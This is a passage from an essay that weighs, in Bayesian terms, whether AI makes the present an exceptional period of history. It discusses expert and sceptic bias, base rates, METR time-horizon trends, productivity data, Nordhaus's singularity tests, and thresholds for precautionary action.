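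If self-importance were making experts exaggerate how quickly AI improves, their forecasts should have been too high. On most of these tests they were too low, so this effect must be weak or something else must outweigh it. Experts could still overestimate how much AI will matter, even if they underestimate what it will be able to do. Nobody will be able to score the panel's ratings of AI's historical impact until 2040.

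### Why the groups are hard to compare

Experts and the public differ in knowledge as well as in what they have at stake. Experts follow the research and use the newest systems, which alone could explain why they expect more progress. The public's lower expectations don't seem to come from a lack of effort, since members of the public who had forecast accurately in earlier studies expected about as much progress as those who had forecast badly.

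People who think AI will transform the world are also more likely to study it, so AI researchers' views would differ from other people's even if working in AI changed nobody's mind. The panel adds further selection because its experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and those who think AI is a passing fad have less reason to take part. This could affect superforecasters too, since they also choose whether to participate. Comparing panel members with one another can't reveal a bias they all share.

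### Reasons to want an ordinary time

One of deBoer's readers wondered whether deBoer himself had an urge to believe the opposite, that the present is an ordinary period of history. This accusation is as easy to make as deBoer's and no better supported, but the suggested motive is just as plausible.

Expecting an ordinary future is comforting. It lets people save for a pension and choose a career without wondering whether either will make sense in twenty years, and they don't have to feel guilty about doing nothing. Tooze describes the same wish for comfort when he complains that anxious people pick reassuring stories from history.

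Looking unimpressed also brings prestige. When the psychologist Teresa Amabile asked people in 1983 to judge book reviewers, they rated those who wrote negative reviews as more intelligent than those who wrote positive ones. Someone who sneers at a new technology gets some of this credit immediately, while someone excited about it risks looking gullible. DeBoer describes current AI systems as mainly a way to produce mediocre student essays and logos for fantasy football teams. This description is funnier but less informative than a list of what the systems could do in 2024.

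Sounding alarmist can damage a person's reputation. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke poured into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two people the experimenters had told to ignore it. A scientist whose colleagues all seem calm is in a similar position. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had tended to predict too little change because, as professionals, they value restraint and distrust drama. An AI researcher's reputation may suffer more from a false warning than from a mistaken silence that many colleagues share.

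Some people also have a professional interest in AI mattering less. Writers, for example, might prefer to think that a machine can't replace them. Superforecasters have a similar interest, because AI may soon do their work. The Institute's ForecastBench compares the predictions of people and AI systems, and the Institute has reported that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The Institute also published superforecasters' predictions of when AI would beat them. Good Judgment, the firm that sells their forecasts, objected to the Institute's summary of those predictions in a response titled *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The firm welcomes AI but says that combining it with superforecasters works best, which may be true but is also what the firm would want its customers to think.

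People at AI companies could easily exaggerate the importance of their product and play down its dangers, because it is flattering to think that the product will change the world and unpleasant to think that it might kill people.

The calculation for biased announcers also applies to people who dismiss the claim. A careful reasoner, with the same error rates as before, says that nothing special is happening in 10% of real turning points and 99% of ordinary times, so a dismissal cuts the odds of a turning point by a factor of 9.9. If half of the people who might dismiss the claim would do so 99% of the time whether or not it was true, a dismissal cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.8. A prior of 10% would then fall to about 6% instead of 1%. Anyone who discounts Amodei's confidence because of his interests should be prepared to discount a sceptic's confidence in the same way.

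### What a fair test would look like

A fair test has to separate expertise from self-interest. Researchers could give specialists in several fields, such as AI, batteries, gene therapy and nuclear fusion, the same briefing and ask them to predict progress in their own field and in all the others. If specialists predict more progress in their own field than outsiders do, and the outsiders prove more accurate, the specialists have inflated its prospects. If the specialists prove more accurate, they knew more. The test should cover several fields because unexpectedly fast progress in one of them, as in AI since 2022, could make exaggerated forecasts look modest.

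The test should also have people predict how much each advance will change figures that can be checked later, such as working hours, death rates or economic growth. Otherwise it would miss people who exaggerate a technology's importance but not what it can do.

Researchers could reduce the problem of self-selection by following people who apply to AI research programmes. Where a programme has more good applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery. The winners and losers would start out with similar beliefs, so any difference a few years later would come from working on AI. The winners would also learn more, so researchers would again have to check whose forecasts were more accurate.

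Sceptics would have to take the same test. A critic who has built a reputation on doubting AI also has a stake, and might predict too little progress for the same reason an enthusiast predicts too much. The Institute's panel will run until 2028 and already plans to find out which of its members are most accurate. It could start by asking them whether they own shares in AI companies or have publicly committed to a view about how much AI will matter.

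## What evidence could outweigh the base rate?

Even a forecaster with no stake in AI needs evidence strong enough to overcome the prior, and the strength required depends enormously on that prior. MacAskill's example is 1 in 100 million, his prior for being among the million most influential people if a hundred trillion people are still to come. Raising that to 1 in 10 takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million. He compares this with a randomised trial that just reaches p = 0.05, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur only 5% of the time if the treatment did nothing. On reasonable assumptions, such a trial has a Bayes factor of about 3, so it would take fifteen independent trials with positive results like this to reach 10 million.

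The claim that AI will bring a change as large as farming or industry this century has a much higher prior probability. If the prior is 15%, which is in the middle of the range that past cases suggested, a Bayes factor of about 6 is enough to reach even odds.

| Prior | Bayes factor needed for 10% | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million trillion | About 10^17 | 10^18 | About 10^19 |
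| 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 100 million | 900 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 111 | 999 | About 9,000 |
| 10% | None | 9 | 81 |
| 15% | None | 5.7 | 51 |
| 30% | None | 2.3 | 21 |

A Bayes factor of 100 raises a probability of 15% to 95%, but raises 1 in 100 million only to 1 in a million. Two people could therefore agree about the evidence and still reach opposite conclusions. Part of the difference in priors is justified, because the lowest ones are for a much bolder claim. But people's priors for that bolder claim also differ by a factor of billions, and no evidence about AI is likely to make up for a difference that large.

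MacAskill doubts that the existing arguments come anywhere near 10 million. They are informal, they mostly concern events that haven't happened, and few outside critics have examined them closely. He sees little reason to give them much more weight than one good trial.

Gregory Lewis, who had questioned how narrow MacAskill's final range was, noticed that the range is also hard to reconcile with this argument. A final probability of 0.1% is 100,000 times as high as 1 in 100 million. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is for a century and the second for individuals, but most of it has to come from evidence. MacAskill answered that the evidence was that we live early, on a single planet, at a time of fast growth. If these arguments, which are also informal, can raise the probability that much, an argument about AI could presumably raise it by more than a factor of 3.

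### Strong evidence in ordinary life

Mark Xu points out in *Strong evidence is common* that people encounter evidence with enormous Bayes factors all the time. Before he introduces himself, the odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best 1 to a million. Once he has said his name, most people would bet at 20 to 1 that it matches his driving licence. His introduction therefore had a Bayes factor of 20 million, twice what MacAskill asks for.

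Scott Alexander makes the same point in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, where he calls prior probabilities "easy-come, easy-go". The prior probability of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but a newborn who could see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should abandon that number at once. Raising the probability from 0.05% to 99% takes a Bayes factor of about 200,000, which is believable because hardly any maternity ward elsewhere has a similar view.

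Names are strong evidence because a false name could be almost anything. If 1 person in 1,000 gives a false name and picks it at random from a million names, the chance that somebody who isn't Mark Xu claims to be is only one in a billion. Famous names are weaker evidence, because people who are joking tend to choose them. One of Xu's readers said he would be suspicious of a stranger who introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the first prime minister of Singapore, even though that name is just as rare.

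The belief that one's own age is decisive is more like the second name, because so many people have made that same mistake.

Xu also suggests that it may be easy to find out whether you are among the best 1% of stock traders, since even odds require a Bayes factor of only 99 (he says 200). Satvik Beri, who works in data science, disagrees. Markets can favour one strategy for a long time, so a trader with an ordinary strategy may have an excellent year and look just like a skilled one. Studies of hedge funds have also found that five good years are almost useless for predicting the next.

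### The limit on any piece of evidence

The traders illustrate a general rule. Let e be the probability that the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. The probability of the evidence if the claim is true can't exceed 1, so

Bayes factor = P(evidence if true) ÷ P(evidence if false) ≤ 1 ÷ e

If one mediocre trader in ten has a record as good as yours, your record has a Bayes factor of at most 10. Another of Xu's readers applied a similar idea to driving licences. If 1 person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, checking a stranger's licence can't make you more than 99.9% sure of their name.

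For an argument, e is the chance that someone would have produced an equally convincing argument for a false conclusion. The rate at which experts publish mistakes is a rough guide to e. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum, because many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Even with lives at stake, hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

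If e is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the maximum Bayes factor of a single argument is between 100 and 1,000. That could easily be enough to convince someone who starts at 15%, but it would raise a starting probability of 1 in 100 million to at most 1 in 100,000. Only a combination of independent arguments can exceed this limit. Three of them, each with an e of 1 in 200, could have a combined Bayes factor of 8 million. But the main arguments about AI share many premises, such as the assumption that research can speed up a great deal, and a mistake in a shared premise would undermine all of them.

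### Can a prior be too stubborn?

The same fallibility applies to the argument for a tiny prior. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report really gives is the risk if its argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

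Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Suppose someone is 99% sure that the right prior for the claim that we are among the most influential people ever is 1 in 100 million, and thinks that if it isn't, the right prior is 1 in 100. Averaging the two by how likely each is to be right, they should start from about 1 in 10,000. A person would need extraordinary trust in a piece of abstract reasoning to start anywhere near 1 in 100 million. Someone who finds the case for AI's importance nearly conclusive should also move back towards uncertainty, because the reasoning behind that case could be wrong too.

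Lewis also distrusted such a prior because estimating the future population is a strange way to learn about a physical risk. Before anyone had modelled the climate after a nuclear war, someone could have made such an estimate and concluded that nuclear winter almost certainly didn't threaten human survival, because otherwise the people who could prevent it would be astonishingly influential. MacAskill's argument also allows that the danger could be real but impossible to prevent, or that humanity might have had a short future anyway. Even so, scientists could have inferred a good deal about their results before doing the research.

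*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends priors that shrink as the claimed stakes grow. It considers them the most promising way to justify refusing a stranger like the one in Yudkowsky's example, but accepts that evidence may overcome them. This seems the right compromise, because a very low prior is reasonable if observations can still move it. Such a prior becomes suspect when combined with a rule that no argument may count for more than a single clinical trial, because the conclusion is then settled before anyone has looked at the evidence.

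### What the measurements of AI show

The weight of any evidence about AI depends on how likely that evidence would be if AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology, compared with how likely it would be if a new growth mode is starting. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models two futures of this sort, one in which AI adds modestly to growth, as earlier information technology did, and one in which its effect is comparable to that of past industrial revolutions. The paper notes, however, that there is little quantitative evidence about how much AI would affect productivity.

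The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, usually the length of task that a system completes with 50% success. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month in a little over a year.

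If a new growth mode is starting, a trend like METR's is almost bound to appear. But ordinary technologies can also improve very quickly. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, while the world economy grew at its usual pace. In addition, most of METR's tasks are in software, where a program can check the answer, and AI might improve quickly there while making slow progress in laboratories and factories. So the trend raises the odds of a new growth mode, but not by a large factor.

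The share of AI research done by AI is more relevant, because Karnofsky's case depends on automated research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures. An outside test had less impressive results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

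AI could also do a quarter of the work without making it go much faster. If AI instantly finished 26% of the work that people used to do, and people did the rest at their old speed, all the work together would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The gain would be smaller if some of AI's share is extra work that people wouldn't otherwise have done, and larger if AI also helps people with their own share.

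A sustained doubling in the speed of development from AI would be more telling evidence. In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic considers whether this has happened. An ordinary tool could also cause a lasting doubling, but one would be much less surprising at the beginning of a new growth mode. As of early October, the company had apparently not announced that its models had crossed its threshold for AI research.

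Even a doubling would matter far more if it led to further gains. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another 70% as large. The improvements would then shrink toward zero, adding up to about 3.3 times the first one. If each is instead 110% as large as the last, they keep growing until something else, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, stops them. The share of research that AI leads could look the same in both cases for some time. To tell them apart, researchers need to measure how much each gain in AI's ability adds to the next, separately from the effect of companies buying more computers.

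### What the economy shows

An ordinary AI boom would be hard to see in national statistics. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* cites one estimate that AI could raise world output by up to 4% over the next decade, and another that the gain would be about 4% by 2040. The first estimate implies at most about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. American productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next for unrelated reasons.

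Estimates of American productivity growth in 2025 show the difficulty. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson put it at roughly 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Fortune, February 2026). He thought AI had moved from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", though he wanted to see several more periods of strong growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. The latest official figure is 2.3%, as the Polish financial daily Parkiet reported in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). The figure for 2024 is 3.2%, so growth slowed in the year Brynjolfsson thought the harvest phase had begun.

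Enthusiasts also point out that output has been growing much faster than employment. The Economist found that output growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of all years since 1950. A gap of that size therefore has an e of about 1 in 3 and a Bayes factor of at most about 3. The same article reports the economist Jason Furman's estimate that investment in data centres and similar projects accounted for around 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. This shows that investors expect a lot from AI, but they could be wrong, as they were when they built far too many railways.

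CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives another explanation for high productivity. After a downturn, firms cut the extra hours of work they had been paying for, so output per hour rises without any new technology. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013 to 2019, while output grew at nearly its old rate. Capital input also grew more slowly, which doesn't fit with machines replacing workers.

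### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus's search for early signs of runaway growth was more systematic. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first worked out what the economy should look like as it approaches growth of more than 20% a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows six indicators from the 2021 version of his paper:

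1. How easily capital, such as machines and software, can replace labour.
2. Whether productivity growth is rising.
3. Whether a rising share of income goes to the owners of capital.
4. Whether capital is growing faster than output.
5. Whether information technology makes up a growing share of capital.
6. Whether official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth.

In 2015, four of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity came out negative or ambiguous. The tests on capital's share of income and on information technology were weakly positive, but when he extended their trends, both put the singularity about a century or more away. In his model, growth passes 20% a year when capital takes about 80% of all income. Capital's share was rising by roughly half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100.

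One of these signs has since become a little stronger. Labour's share of output in American businesses outside farming fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, which The Tribune reports is the lowest since records began in 1947. The non-labour share, now 47%, would still take almost 70 years to reach 80% if it rose by half a point a year, so the forecast has hardly changed.

However, the tests may give little warning of a sudden change. Nordhaus remarked that labour productivity doubles when an aeroplane needs one pilot instead of two, but becomes infinite when it needs none. Similarly, AI that does 90% of most jobs might leave the shares of income nearly unchanged, while AI that does those jobs entirely could change the shares very quickly.

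A reader in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* still thought the tests had some value. Periods of acceleration and stagnation both tend to continue, so a long stagnation should delay the expected date of a singularity by perhaps 20 to 40 years. On economic trends alone, this reader would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 somewhat below 50%.

An earlier version of the Stanford tracker, also called *Tracking the economic singularity*, warns that its indicators are consistent with a takeoff in growth but don't prove that one is coming. How strongly they support a takeoff depends on how often they would look the same without one. Capital's share of income was rising long before modern AI, so another small rise is about as likely without a takeoff as with one, which means its Bayes factor is close to 1.

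### Putting the evidence together

Nobody has measured how likely these findings would be under each hypothesis. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the calculation, and readers can replace them with their own.

| Evidence | If AI is ordinary | If a new growth mode is starting | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon doubles every few months | 40% | 80% | 2 |
| AI leads a quarter of research at a leading company, given the row above | 50% | 75% | 1.5 |
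| American growth and productivity still close to normal | 90% | 70% | 0.8 |

The second row's factor is modest because the same skill at software explains both that row and the first. The three factors multiply to a Bayes factor of about 2.3, which would raise a prior of 15% to 29%, and 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 430. But the 15% was for a change at any time this century, and much of this evidence concerns the next few years. Someone whose prior is only 5% for a new growth mode that is already starting would end up at 11%.

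A lasting doubling in the speed of AI research would have a far greater effect. Suppose it has a 60% chance of happening by 2030 if a new growth mode is starting, and a 5% chance if AI is ordinary. If it happened, the Bayes factor would be 12, and a 29% probability of a new growth mode would rise to 83%. If it didn't, the factor would be 40% ÷ 95%, or about 0.4, and the probability would fall from 29% to 15%. Anyone who would treat the doubling as strong evidence for a new growth mode has to accept its absence as evidence against one.

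Several other results would count against a new growth mode:

- AI comes to lead nearly all AI research, but the research goes hardly any faster. This would be the most damaging, because it would mean that something other than a shortage of researchers was holding progress back.
- Time horizons keep growing on tasks with clear answers and stall on the untidy work that people do in offices and laboratories.
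- AI companies have to keep increasing their spending just to maintain the same rate of improvement.
- By the late 2030s, AI is in use throughout the economy but productivity still grows by about 2% a year, as it did on average after 1947.

Strong growth would be evidence for a turning point, but the evidence would build up more slowly than one might expect. Suppose annual productivity growth normally averages 2% and would average 4% at the start of a new growth mode, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in both cases. A single year at 4% would then have a Bayes factor of about 7, and three in a row would have one of about 400 if the years were independent. But booms and recoveries last for several years, so the combined Bayes factor should be much lower than 400.

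The nearest thing to unmistakable evidence would be a world economy that grew by 10% or more a year for several years. That has never happened, and it would be very hard to explain without a new growth mode. But this evidence would arrive only after the change was well under way, when people had already made many of the important decisions.

None of this evidence could strongly support the boldest claim, that no century will ever matter as much as this one. Suppose we became certain that AI will transform the world by 2100. There was about a 15% chance of that even if this isn't the most important century, so the Bayes factor for the bold claim is at most 1 ÷ 0.15, or about 7. A prior of 1 in 1,000 would rise to no more than 0.7%. Raising it much further would require evidence about what happens after that transformation, above all evidence that the result will be permanent, and no current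 measurement of AI bears directly on that.

### Acting before the odds are even

People often have to act before they have strong evidence. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because sending home someone who is having one is much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid the much worse mistake of convicting an innocent person.

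The probability at which acting becomes worthwhile depends on the costs of the two mistakes:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A 50% threshold is right only when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary admission, a hospital should admit anyone with at least a 1% chance of having one. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when the defendant is at least 90% likely to be guilty.

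Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* to illustrate the danger of getting this wrong. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster rockets, argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. A NASA manager replied, "My God, Thiokol. When do you want me to launch – next April?" Even a small chance of failure justified waiting for warmer weather, so the engineers didn't have to show that failure was more likely than not. The shuttle broke up after launch, and all seven people on board died.

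Price suggests the risk of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten humanity. A standard this strict would forbid almost anything if it were applied to every speculative danger. Price acknowledges this, but replies that leading AI scientists put the probability of disaster far above tiny values. Readers may want to discount those estimates for bias, but even a tenth of a 5% estimate is 0.5%, which is enough to justify many precautions.

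How probable a turning point must be to justify acting on it depends on the action. Suppose that, if AI is about to transform the world, careless development would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year's world output. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A $10 billion research programme that prevented 1% of the damage would save $1 trillion, so it would be worth funding at any probability above 1%. A long halt to AI development might prevent half of the damage but cost $20 trillion in lost benefits, so it would be worthwhile only above 40%. Counting human extinction as a much greater loss would lower both thresholds, while doubts about whether the measures would work would raise them. On these figures, someone who puts the probability at 29% has good reason to support the programme but no clear reason to support the halt.

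False alarms can do harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread, and a few hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. A needless delay to AI could hold up life-saving medicines. Governments may also keep emergency powers after the emergency ends, and the Americans who expected the world to end soon were more willing to accept martial law.

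Anyone who takes precautions whenever the chance of danger is at least 1% should expect up to 99 false alarms for every real danger. The hospital can accept these because a patient admitted unnecessarily only spends a night in bed. But the Xhosa who killed their cattle in 1856 and 1857 because of a prophecy had nothing left to eat by the time they knew it was false. At low probabilities, the best precautions are therefore ones people can reverse, such as testing a new AI system for another month before release.
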